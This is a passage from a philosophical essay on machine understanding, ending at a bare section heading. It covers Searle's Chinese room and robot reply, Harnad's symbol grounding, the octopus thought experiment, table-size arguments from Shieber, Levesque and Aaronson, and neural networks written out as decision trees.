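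Searle is right that the reply gives up his opponents' original claim, but this doesn't support the everyday objection to conditional rules, because a robot whose computer runs only conditional rules might still understand if it has the right links to the world. His thought experiment also has the same gap as his answer to the systems reply, since it shows only what the man in the robot doesn't know. If the robot damaged something, we wouldn't hold the man responsible. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly argued in 1988 that English is understood by people rather than by their brains, so we shouldn't expect the man who plays the part of the robot's brain to understand Chinese.

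Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the theory that thinking is computation, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs. But he thought the right causal connections to the world could supply what was missing, and that a connection through a man in the robot's head was the wrong kind. He argued that Searle had wrongly inferred from the failure of this one connection that every connection would fail. Fodor admitted that he couldn't say what the right kind was.

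Searle replied by supposing that egg foo yung does cause the symbol for egg foo yung to appear in the room. If the man doesn't learn from this what the symbol means, Searle argued, the link has added nothing. If he does learn it, his understanding matters, not the link that produced it. This argument is persuasive if someone inside has to interpret the symbols. On a causal theory, the link makes the symbol mean egg foo yung whether or not the man finds out, and nobody has to interpret it, just as nobody inside a brain reads its nerve signals.

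By 1991 Fodor had changed his answer. He now held that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between, so Searle in his room wasn't running the program. Searle called this argument "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms. Fodor's condition would also mean that Turing's paper machine never ran a chess program, which is hard to believe.

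This exchange stemmed from a disagreement about whether meaning depends on anything outside the head. Searle thought that someone hallucinating a tree could have exactly the same experience as someone seeing one, so the workings of the brain must be enough to make the experience about a tree. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that simulates a world for it, couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. It would have had no contact with brains or vats, so its words couldn't refer to them. Searle never accepted Putnam's view that meaning depends on connections with the world, though many philosophers came to share it.

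### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad accepted that Searle had refuted the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation, and tried to say what was missing. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of shapes, finds only more strings, and never learns what any of them means. Harnad thought a person who already had a first language might just manage it, because people have deciphered ancient languages in something like this way, using what they knew about the world. He thought the task was impossible if Chinese had to be the learner's first language.

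The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Harnad wrote in a note that all of Chinese literature would help a person trying to learn Chinese no more than a Chinese-only dictionary would. A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, although he wrote this almost thirty years before anyone built a large one.

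Harnad wasn't satisfied with Fodor's answer that the symbols need connecting to the world in the right way, because he thought finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of explaining how people think. He proposed that a system first stores copies of what its sensors receive, which lets it compare one horse with another. It then learns which features separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has done the same for "stripes", it can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features, while rules would combine the names.

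Most words wouldn't need grounding of their own. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) reports that, according to studies of dictionaries, as few as 1,000 words may be enough to define all the others, and that these words are among those children learn earliest.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, separated the usual Turing test, which he called the "pen-pal" version, from a robotic one. To pass the robotic test, a machine must also be able to do whatever a person can do with the things it talks about, over a lifetime. He thinks Searle's argument works against a machine that passes only the pen-pal test, because an operator can do all of that machine's work by manipulating symbols. But turning light into signals isn't symbol manipulation. An operator who only reads the resulting symbols does just part of what the robot does, so his failure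 to understand doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand. This answers Searle more directly than Fodor did, though Searle could still say that a camera doesn't understand anything either.

Harnad wrote in 1990 that passing his tests was no guarantee of subjective meaning, and later that even a grounded robot might lack the feeling of understanding. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues warn in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) that simply pairing a word with an object isn't enough, since the object could then be just another symbol.

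### What would make "hamburger" mean hamburger

The hamburger program is a useful test for theories of meaning because its four initial facts could equally well be about a parcel. Conceptual-role theories hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states inside the system, so the program would need many more of these relations. It would have to connect "hamburger" with beef, buns, hunger and cows, and infer, for example, that a hamburger someone has eaten is no longer on the plate. Each addition would make the parcel interpretation less plausible, because connections to things like beef and hunger don't fit a parcel.

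But someone could relabel "beef" as well, and so on through the whole network. If the network has enough connections, perhaps no other everyday subject would fit. A sceptic can answer that one can always arrange numbers in the same pattern, and that the program surely isn't about numbers. Relations among inner states may therefore explain what a hamburger is like according to the program without explaining why its states are about hamburgers.

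Causal theories add a link to the things themselves. The person who entered the facts by hand could give way to a camera and a rule:

```
if the picture has the features of a hamburger:
    set "a hamburger arrived" to yes
otherwise:
    set "a hamburger arrived" to no
```

Parcels no longer set this fact to yes, so the parcel reading fails. But a plastic hamburger from a shop window might still set it to yes. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "hamburger or plastic hamburger", and the program was right about the plastic one. Beliefs can be mistaken, so a theory of belief has to allow for mistakes, and this one doesn't. Fodor later suggested that plastic hamburgers set off the state only because real ones do, whereas real ones would set it off even if plastic ones didn't. That seems true of people, who would not take plastic for food if they had never learned about food,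 but it is less obviously true of a camera that responds to a round brown shape.

Fred Dretske looked for the standard of error in a system's history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that a state comes to mean something when learning puts it in control of behaviour because of what it indicates. On this view, the program would need an arm and some way to learn. Suppose it starts with random weights for different features of the picture, and pushes a plate towards the customer whenever the weighted total is high enough. A rule strengthens the weights that contributed if the customer eats, and weakens them if the customer sends the plate back. After a few hundred meals, a high total moves the arm because high totals went along with real hamburgers during training. It is then a mistake when a plastic hamburger sets off the arm, and this doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The philosopher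 Ruth Millikan gave natural selection a similar role.

This only partly supplies what Kripke's calculator lacked, because training that never included a plastic hamburger can't settle whether the state means "hamburger" or "round brown thing". In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp happened to produce an exact copy of him. Dretske's theory oddly implies that the copy's thoughts are not yet about anything, because it has no history, even though it would talk just as Davidson did. The theory implies the same about a program that got the trained weights by accident.

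Apart from the camera and the arm, everything these theories require could be implemented as additional conditional rules and stored numbers. If any of the theories is correct, a program of rules with enough structure, contact with the world or training can have states that are about hamburgers, though none of the theories implies that the program would feel anything.

### The octopus on the cable

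In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

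The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of praise B used to send. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless.

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about performance, and the prediction has failed. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears because they have trained on far more text than two people's messages, including much about bears and sticks. The claim is that nobody can learn meaning from words alone, because meaning connects words with what speakers intend to communicate, usually about something outside language. That could be true however well a model answers, but the octopus's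 failure in the story no longer supports it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that people often conflate several such criticisms under the claim that models don't understand, and it drops the word "understanding" to avoid purely verbal disputes.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill objected in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that reference can't be all there is to meaning, since "unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns. They favoured explaining meaning by conceptual roles, which depend on how a system's internal states relate to one another, and thought that language models probably capture important parts of meaning this way. On their view, we can settle the matter only by examining those relations, not from a model's design or training text. This is a good reply to the claim that text-trained models have no semantics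 at all, but it leaves open how a word that does have a referent, such as "hamburger", gets connected to actual hamburgers.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a model's words may refer to things the model has had no contact with. Putnam had pointed out in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. A model may be able to borrow reference from a community in the same way, since its training text has a history that goes back to people who saw elms. This argument is about reference, which is less than understanding. A parrot that learned "elm" from a botanist would have a similar history, so the argument also requires that the model use words in a way that makes it part of the community's linguistic practice, which is harder to establish.

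Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière applied Dretske's kind of theory in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). When developers adjust a model using people's ratings, and the raters prefer true answers, training favours inner states that keep track of facts in the world. They argue that this can give the states meaning of their own, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. The argument depends on what raters reward, because if they reward whatever sounds convincing, the theory would give the states a different function.

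More recent sceptics mostly accept that language models perform well but dispute the explanation. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. People have already given meaning to the text the models learn from, and the models can only reduce that meaning, by making things up. Harnad replied in December 2025 that the right word was "cheating", not "circumvent". He compared the training text to crib notes and thought Turing would have dismissed a test passed with their help. Bender's position had changed little. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna called the models "synthetic text extruding machines" and argued that readers imagine a mind behind the words.

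Harnad's comparison to crib notes fits these models poorly, because they solve problems nobody had solved, while crib notes hold answers somebody wrote down. But he could drop it and keep his main claim, that models have no direct acquaintance with anything their words stand for. He also concedes that a language model can teach a person a new word by defining it in words the person already understands, even if the model has no grounding. So on his view, teaching a lesson well isn't evidence that a machine understands it.

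### When the model has a body

Harnad's 2025 argument relied on language models not being robots. But in March of that year, Google DeepMind had announced Gemini Robotics, a version of its language model Gemini that can also control a robot. Suppose a humanoid robot running such a model picks and packs car parts in a factory and seldom makes a mistake.

This robot would meet the condition set by Searle's critics at Yale, since it would have cameras and limbs connected by a program. How much that matters depends on the theory of meaning. On a causal theory, the factory robot has a stronger claim than a chatbot to mean something, at least by words such as "bracket" or "box", because real brackets and boxes affect its inner states and it acts on them. A robot that existed only in a simulation would be more like Putnam's brain in a vat. It could show that a model can guide a body, but the objects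 it handled would be only numbers in another computer.

A model may be able to act on things without a physical body, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt. A model that edits files on a computer does this with real files. A causal theorist could say that its word "file" is linked to files in a way that its word "hamburger" isn't linked to hamburgers. Harnad wouldn't accept this as grounding, because he requires senses and movement.

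Harnad needn't accept the factory robot either. His robotic test covers everything people can do, and packing car parts is a small fraction of that. He also says that grounding has to start from the senses and work up, whereas a general-purpose model usually learns language from text before anyone connects it to a robot. This objection is less convincing. A child who has heard of hamburgers for years and then eats one doesn't have to learn the word again. Harnad would answer that the child had already grounded other words, but if a robot can later pick out and handle enough ordinary things, it is unclear why the order should matter. On his view, evidence can at least count, since a robot could come closer to passing his test.

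Searle's argument doesn't allow this. He granted from the start that the robot might behave exactly like a person, so it makes no difference how well the factory robot packs. A defender can still imagine an operator inside it doing the model's arithmetic by hand. Even if he worked fast enough to keep up, he wouldn't know that he was packing car parts. By the same reasoning, Searle's argument never relied on robots being clumsy. Anyone who finds his conclusion more plausible because computers cope badly with the physical world loses that support as robots improve.

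Other sceptics think a robot lacks conscious experience. Masi (2024), in an essay that Qeios approved in May 2026, argues that a body may not be enough, although he accepts that human feedback overcomes part of the grounding problem. If understanding has to be conscious, he may be right, and we can learn little about whether a robot is conscious from watching it pack brackets. If understanding requires only states that are about things, the factory robot is a much better candidate than the hamburger program, whose user had to tell it that the food had arrived.

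## How large a table would have to be, and what follows, 2007 to 2026

Searle never said how large his rule book was, and Block thought the size of his tree made no difference to his argument. Several computer scientists have since argued that size matters a great deal, partly because a judge can use it to rule out a table of ready-made replies without looking inside the machine.

### Proof by questioning

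In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepted that a machine could conceivably pass the test from memory, so passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thought a very slightly weaker kind of proof, taken from theoretical computer science, would be enough.

In an interactive proof, someone becomes convinced of a claim by asking questions chosen at random. Suppose Peter says that two large networks of points and lines have different patterns, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one network, shuffles its points and asks him which one it was. He can tell if the patterns differ, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy fits both networks and he has to guess. He has a one in two chance of guessing right each time, so his chance of doing it twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

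Shieber treats a judge in the Turing test like Victoria. Here, a machine has a general ability to converse if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The judge tries k of them at random, and the machine replies sensibly in three-quarters. If it lacked the general ability, the chance of doing this well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

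Shieber adds the premise that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything and its storage doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had said that a test of behaviour can't check a condition like this, because it concerns the inside of the machine. Shieber answers that the test can check it if the conversation is long enough. A small table could cover the conversations the judge tries, but nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be. The table therefore has to cover a large share of all possible conversations, and their number multiplies with every word.

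To find out how long is long enough, he deliberately overestimated what the universe could store. He allowed one binary digit, or bit, in every region 10^-35 metres across, because he said that storing anything in a smaller region would create a black hole. That gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us is smaller than 10^79 cubic metres, so it holds at most 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. English carries about one bit per character, so each further character roughly doubles the number of likely texts. That number passes 10^200 after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Even if the universe could store 10^1,200 bits, a conversation of under five minutes would be too long for a table.

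A very large table would also be slow, because signals need time to cross it. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated that this delay reduces the limit on conversation length to about 27 seconds, however big the universe is. A table filling a sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could sustain a conversation for less than six seconds.

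The same arithmetic applies to language models. If a model's trillion 16-bit weights were used to store a table of replies, the table could cover only about the first 44 characters of a conversation, or nine words. A model that can discuss almost anything for an hour is therefore not a table, though it may have memorised some of its answers.

One weakness is that judges don't choose conversations at random. They tend to open with "How are you?", and a table could store replies to popular openings, though a single remark that nobody foresaw would expose the table. The compactness premise is a more serious problem. Searle would reject it, because he thought a program could be as compact as you like and still understand nothing. Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument against the test and hasn't shown that passing is enough for intelligence.

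In 1976 the philosopher James Moor suggested that passing the Turing test is good evidence of thinking but not proof of it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* points out that Block's machine is an objection only to readings of the test on which passing logically guarantees intelligence. By Shieber's calculation, the evidence that a machine has not memorised its replies becomes overwhelming within a minute.

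### Adding twenty numbers

Nobody in 1980 could say what a rule book for Chinese would contain, which made it hard to judge what someone would learn by memorising one. In 2009 the computer scientist Levesque proposed a simpler room in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* The operator doesn't know how to add. People hand him a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back their sum.

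The first book, Book A, is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The operator uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and continues until he reaches an entry, which he copies out. He isn't adding, even if he has memorised the whole book. So far this supports Searle, because the operator gives the right answers without having the ability to add.

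The sheet has 200 digits, so Book A needs 10^200 entries. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, Levesque's generous figure, each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. A book with only 10^20 entries would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of covering a random sheet.

Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a table of the sums of any two single digits, which has 100 entries, and a procedure that amounts to this:

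```
set the carry to 0
for each column of digits, from right to left:
    set the total to the carry
    for each of the twenty digits in the column:
        add the digit to the total, using the table
    write down the last digit of the total
    set the carry to the digits in front of it
write the carry in front of the answer
```

No column can total more than 199, so the operator never handles more than three digits at once. In Levesque's version, each of the 200 digits takes three look-ups, or 600 in all. Levesque says that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add, since most of us learned in much the same way.

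Levesque then varies the size of the table. Book D works on two columns at a time with a table of 100 × 100 entries. Book C comes with a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. That is 10^20 sums, which he thought was about the limit of what anyone could build. The operator uses the device to add the numbers on the sheet one after another. Levesque counts both as adding, because they do what Book B does in larger units. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the operator got the answer from the device in one step, the operator wouldn't be adding.

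Levesque therefore doesn't object to tables as such. Strictly speaking, Book B covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, as Book A does. He says we extend a "courtesy" to someone who has memorised Book B, because one more page would let him add a list of any length, which no extra page would do for Book A.

Levesque thinks a book without a complete table could not produce the right sums by a method that isn't addition. The operator would have to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If this works for any list, we would call it addition, however strange the method. Similarly, when a much faster way of multiplying long numbers appeared in 1962, mathematicians accepted it as multiplication, although it looks quite unlike the method people learn at school.

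### From adding to Chinese

Levesque uses the summation room to argue against Searle's claim that he could memorise the rule book for Chinese without learning Chinese. Some conversation is easy to fake, and a man who says only "I love the Yankees!" might pass for a fanatical baseball fan. But an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than a sum. If nobody can fake adding with a book that could exist, Levesque sees no reason to think that anyone could fake Chinese with one. He admits that we can only speculate about what the Chinese book would be like.

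This argument works well for skill. Knowing how to add is just being able to find sums by a general method, and the operator can do that without knowing that he is adding. Levesque points out that the book might use unfamiliar shapes for the digits, and that the operator may never have heard of addition. He compares the operator to Bob, who speaks French, Alice's first language. Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language even if he doesn't know that it is hers.

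But an operator who had learned to add in unfamiliar shapes couldn't check a restaurant bill, because he wouldn't connect the shapes with prices. Someone who had memorised a book for Chinese might also converse well and still not know which word to use for the hamburger in front of him. Searle would say that knowing what words refer to is exactly the understanding he meant. Levesque's argument gives a good reason to credit the operator with a general ability to converse in Chinese, which is understanding in its most modest sense, but it doesn't show that he has this knowledge.

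Levesque also wasn't sure that a book for Chinese could exist. A language model's program and weights are now such a book, although it is far too long to memorise. It doesn't first translate the Chinese for the operator, which Levesque recognised would be cheating because it would rely on what the operator already understood.

### What a sceptic would have to prove

Aaronson used the table to clarify what someone would have to show to prove that no computer could ever pass the test. People decide that others are conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, and he allowed up to 10^20 bits for this. There are finitely many conversations within that limit, so a table of suitable replies exists mathematically, and a program could in principle read from it. Nobody can therefore show that it is impossible in principle for a program to pass. Penrose, for example, would have to show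 that passing takes too much time or memory.

According to Aaronson, such a sceptic needs to claim that any program that passed the test would be exponentially inefficient in the test's length, so that the giant table is essentially the best anyone can do. If that were true, no computer in our universe could even simulate a human brain's side of a long conversation.

Nobody has proved this, partly because it is a claim about all possible programs. Analysing one method can show that it is slow, but a proof would have to rule out every faster one, including those nobody has thought of. Conversing like a person is much harder to define than a puzzle, and Aaronson noted in 2011 that computer scientists couldn't yet produce such a proof even for well-defined puzzles. Nearly all of them believed that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve, but they couldn't prove it,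 and they had found that whole families of proof techniques would fail.

The claim may also be false. Anyone who thinks the brain is itself an efficient computer would conclude that no one has proved the claim because it is false. Language models make it look much less likely to be true. A model's weights take up the same space however long the conversation is, and its computing time grows far more slowly than exponentially. A defender would have to argue that these models still fail a sufficiently strict test, and that passing it would take astronomical resources.

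The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but be practically impossible to find. Training has at least found compact programs that can discuss almost any subject, so this version has also become harder to defend.

### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott's case for granting even the impossible table a mind rests on three ground rules:

- The table must cover every possible conversation, without tricks. By his count an hour's test needs about 10^17,500 nodes.
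- Its replies must not come from thinking beings who acted out all the conversations.
- It must remain an open possibility that a program could model a human mind, leaving aside conscious experience.

The second rule excludes the team of writers in Block's story. McDermott starts with an actor who answers the judge live, which is obviously cheating. He then imagines an actor for each possible first message, each recording a reply just before the judge types. The judge hears only one of these replies, but is still talking to an actor. The actors then work two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree before the test begins. He finds no point at which recording earlier turns cheating into a fair entry. Block, by contrast, thought it mattered that his programmers never heard the judge's questions.

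Under the third rule, suppose that someone has a program that models Block's aunt. In outline it is a loop:

```
repeat until the hour is up:
    read the judge's message
    work out a reply, using what is in memory
    print the reply
    update the memory
```

An automatic procedure can turn this loop into a table. Because the hour limits how often the loop can repeat, the procedure can write out each repetition separately. Programmers' tools do this on a small scale to make software faster. Because the number of possible messages is finite, the procedure can replace "read the judge's message" with a separate branch for each one. Within a branch the message is fixed, so it can calculate the reply in advance. What remains is a "gigantic list of if statements", such as these:

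```
if the 1st message is "It's sunny today":
    print "The forecast was for rain."
if the 1st message is "It's sunny today"
and the 2nd is "What's your husband's name?":
    print "Herb."
```

The original program stored the husband's name once. In the list, "Herb" appears in an enormous number of branches, and the memory is no longer needed. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, since its abilities never changed, and finds no plausible answer.

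This is a difficulty for anyone who dismisses the table just because it is a list of conditional rules. But each step moves some of the work to before the test. A student who solves a problem on Monday and reads out the solution on Tuesday did the thinking on Monday, and one could say the same of the table. There doesn't have to be a single step at which the thinking disappears, just as there is no single hair whose loss makes a man bald.

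McDermott's second rule strengthens this reply. To fill in a branch, the procedure must do the calculation the model would have done in that conversation. If that calculation is thinking when the model does it, it seems to be thinking when the procedure does it too. The table would then be a recording of someone's thoughts, which the rule forbids. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", but that describes the procedure's own steps, not the model's calculations that it carries out.

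He admits that his argument won't persuade anyone who rejects the third rule. If no program could model a mind, he would grant that a program that passed was unintelligent, but he compares this to granting that a perpetual-motion machine would get poor mileage.

### A formula for compactness

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, from 2026, makes compactness the definition. A system's intelligence density is

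log N / C

where C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. A system "knows" a subject if N grows without limit as the questions get longer while C stays the same.

The paper estimates that the school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the table for single digits. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, and the logarithm of that in base 2 is about 6.6n. The density is therefore about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit ones. Other ways of doing arithmetic turn out differently:

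| System | What longer numbers require | Density | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | exponentially more entries | falls towards zero | memorises |
| Fixed-width adding circuit | a proportionally larger circuit | stays about the same | computes without knowing |
| General method | only more scrap paper | grows without limit | knows |

By this definition, a program of conditional rules without loops can never know a subject, because it can read only about as much input as it has instructions for reading. Adding a loop to the same rules may allow the program to know one. A decision tree with twenty tests and the six-rule adding machine differ in the same way.

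The paper also takes the fact that no finite table can list the sum of every pair of numbers as proof that the rule book for Chinese must contain a general method. But the proof works only if the visitor has unlimited time, and Block's test lasts an hour. The paper concedes that his challenge "appears to survive" when conversations have a fixed length, but replies that the table would be too large. It calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries. This is a good reply, but like Shieber's and Levesque's arguments, it relies on the size of the universe rather than on infinity.

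A more basic problem is that the definition is very easy to satisfy. A program that prints whatever the user types has a tiny description and no limit on its outputs, which are as independent as the inputs, so its density grows without limit. The paper treats correctness separately, relative to a subject, so this program could count as knowing only how to copy. But then a high density doesn't show that what a system knows is difficult or interesting.

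The paper also says it has refuted Searle's axiom that syntax isn't enough for semantics, wherever someone can specify which answers are correct. It identifies meaning with the right choice and order of operations for a given subject. But the hamburger program's operations, in the same order, would also suit a question about parcels, so they don't determine the subject. The paper accepts that an arrangement of operations has meaning only together with a specified subject, but Searle's complaint was that people supply the subject. The paper leaves "understanding", by which it means building and changing the rules themselves, to later work.

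### The pocket calculator

A pocket calculator is compact and gives correct sums for numbers nobody stored in it, but it presumably doesn't understand what numbers are. Its compactness shows only that one method covers many cases. Under the 2026 definition, a calculator with a fixed number of digits only computes. That classification changes if its method can use extra memory for longer numbers, though extra memory seems unlikely to give it understanding.

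A program's small size may be better evidence of understanding if the program converses than if it only does sums. Sums follow from a few rules, whatever is being counted, whereas sensible answers about restaurants depend on many facts. A program can't store an answer to every question, so it has to store such facts, or something equivalent, and reuse them. Aaronson reports that many of Searle's critics reason this way. They say that explaining how a small program could pass the Turing test requires supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

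He found this extremely interesting but hesitated to accept it as an account of sentience, since it implies that a short program could be sentient while a table with the same behaviour is not, purely because the program is smaller. The argument is easier to defend as a claim about what a machine contains. On conceptual-role theories, a network of reusable facts about restaurants helps make a state mean "hamburger". On causal theories, the network still needs a connection to actual hamburgers, and making it more compact does not create that connection.

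Compactness also doesn't guarantee that the facts in a model fit together as a person's would. The model trained on Manhattan directions gave accurate routes, but the map they implied was badly wrong. A collection of partly reliable shortcuts would explain this.

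## Neural networks written out as nested conditionals, 2014 to 2026

People often say that modern AI has left if-statements behind. Programmers have largely stopped writing rules about hamburgers or antibiotics by hand, but the neural networks they now train contain conditionals of their own. One common kind of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, applies a single rule to the weighted sum of its inputs:

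```
if the sum is above 0:
    pass on the sum
otherwise:
    pass on 0
```

Two such units can calculate how far apart two numbers are:

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

If a is 7 and b is 4, the first unit passes on 3 and the second, whose sum is −3, passes on 0, so the output is 3. If a is 4 and b is 7, the first unit passes on 0 and the second passes on 3. The whole network does the same as one if-statement:

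```
if a is greater than b:
    answer a - b
otherwise:
    answer b - a
```

Each unit is on when it passes on its sum and off otherwise. Two units have four on-off patterns, but the if-statement needs only two branches. The units can't both be on, because a would have to be both larger and smaller than b. They are both off only when a equals b, and then the second branch correctly gives 0.

### Counting the branches

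Ten units have 2^10 = 1,024 on-off patterns, but if they form one layer with only two inputs, at most 56 of these patterns can occur, each in its own region. The two inputs are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and each unit switches on or off along a straight line. One line divides the plane into two regions, a second line that crosses it makes four, and a third can make seven. The tenth line adds at most ten more, for a total of 56. Within a region the same units stay on, so the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each region therefore corresponds to a branch of an if-statement.

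Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula. One layer of n units with d inputs has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Ten units and two inputs give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. With ten inputs the formula gives the full 1,024, and most networks have far more inputs than that.

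Adding layers can raise the number of regions much faster than widening a single layer. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. The two-unit network maps both (7, 4) and (4, 7) to 3, so whatever a later layer does with 3 applies to both inputs, just as one cut through folded paper makes several holes. Twenty units in a single layer can divide a line into at most 21 pieces. If the same units form ten layers of two, and each layer folds the line once, they can divide it into more than a thousand. The number of regions still can't exceed 2^N for N units.

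### From a network to a tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes how to write out a whole network as nested conditionals. The tree first tests whether each unit in the first layer is on. Given those answers, the first two layers' multiplications combine into weighted sums of the original inputs, which the tree uses to test the second layer's units. It continues through the remaining layers, and each path ends in a formula for the output. The tree's outputs are exactly the same as the network's.

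In one experiment, Aytekin trained a small network to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. It had four units before the output, so its tree had 16 ends. Most of them were unreachable, because a number below −1.16, for example, can't also be above 0.32. Without the impossible paths, the network comes to this:

```
if x is below -1.16:
    answer -3.67x - 3.22
otherwise, if x is below 0.11:
    answer -1.00x - 0.12
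otherwise, if x is below 0.32:
    answer 2.37x - 0.50
otherwise, if x is 1 or below:
    answer 0.55x + 0.09
otherwise:
    answer 3.47x - 2.83
```

For 2 these rules give 4.11, close to the correct 4, but for 10 they give 31.87 instead of 100. The branches are also lopsided, although a number and its negative have the same square. Anyone who reads the rules can see that this network has no general method of squaring, but the mere fact that the network is equivalent to some set of rules does not show this.

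Larger networks are much harder to read. A first layer of 64 units gives up to 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion. Each test also checks a weighted sum of many inputs, which rarely corresponds to a question as simple as "was the hamburger burned?"

Exact conversions of ReLU networks into decision trees existed before Aytekin's. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives one in which each unit becomes a stage of the tree, and notes that the tree grows exponentially with the network. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) limits this growth by building only the branches that actual data follow. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) similarly treats each decision a network makes as one path through a tree.

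Decision trees can also be converted into neural networks. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows that a three-layer network can reproduce any decision tree, using 2^h − 1 units in its first layer for a tree of height h. So trees and networks don't differ sharply in what they can compute, although one may need far more space than the other.

### The table equivalent to a language model

Aytekin's method doesn't give a usable tree for most language models, because they rely on smooth functions. A ReLU has one corner, at 0, where the rule changes. A smooth curve bends everywhere, so Aytekin treats it as having infinitely many straight pieces. This makes the tree infinitely wide, which Aytekin concedes "might not be a useful result". Language models also multiply together numbers they have calculated from the text, so their output isn't a simple weighted sum even within a small region.

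However, a digital computer stores each number with limited precision, and a language model accepts only a limited amount of text. If the computer always rounds in the same way, a finite table can reproduce the model's output for every input. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reads texts of 100 tokens. There are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible texts, and the table needs a row for each, with a probability for every token that could come next.

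In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved this equivalence for any vocabulary and text length, and wrote out a complete table for a tiny model. Its vocabulary was 0 and 1 and it read at most three digits, so there were 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they estimated that the table would have about 10^9632 entries. GPT-3 was trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so its training data can have included only a negligible share of the texts it can continue.

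Most of the rows would contain gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only the tokens that could sensibly come next. If there were ten of these at each point, the 100-token table would shrink from 10^500 rows to about 10^104, still more than the number of particles in the observable universe. But a model also produces output for gibberish input, so a table that computed exactly the same function would need the gibberish rows too.

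### Writing one token at a time

The table gives only the next token. To write a reply, a program has to look up one row after another and add each new token to the text, as Karpathy's small model does with each letter. Each pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps, much as a path through a tree does. But the model can store intermediate results in the text, because each new token becomes part of the next input. To add twenty long numbers, it can write down a running total after each one and read it on later passes. Keller and Eisenmann report that developers train "reasoning" models to write out such steps before they answer, and that this improves the models' results on logic problems.

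A model that works through a problem over thousands of passes has a loop and a memory, which a decision tree lacks. The memory is limited because the oldest token is dropped once the text reaches its maximum length, but an agent can get around this by saving notes outside the model and reading them back later. "A giant decision tree" may be a fair description of one pass through some networks, but it is a poor description of the whole process. Loops and memory are still conditional rules, though, so adding them does not take AI beyond rules.

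### Same function, different organisation

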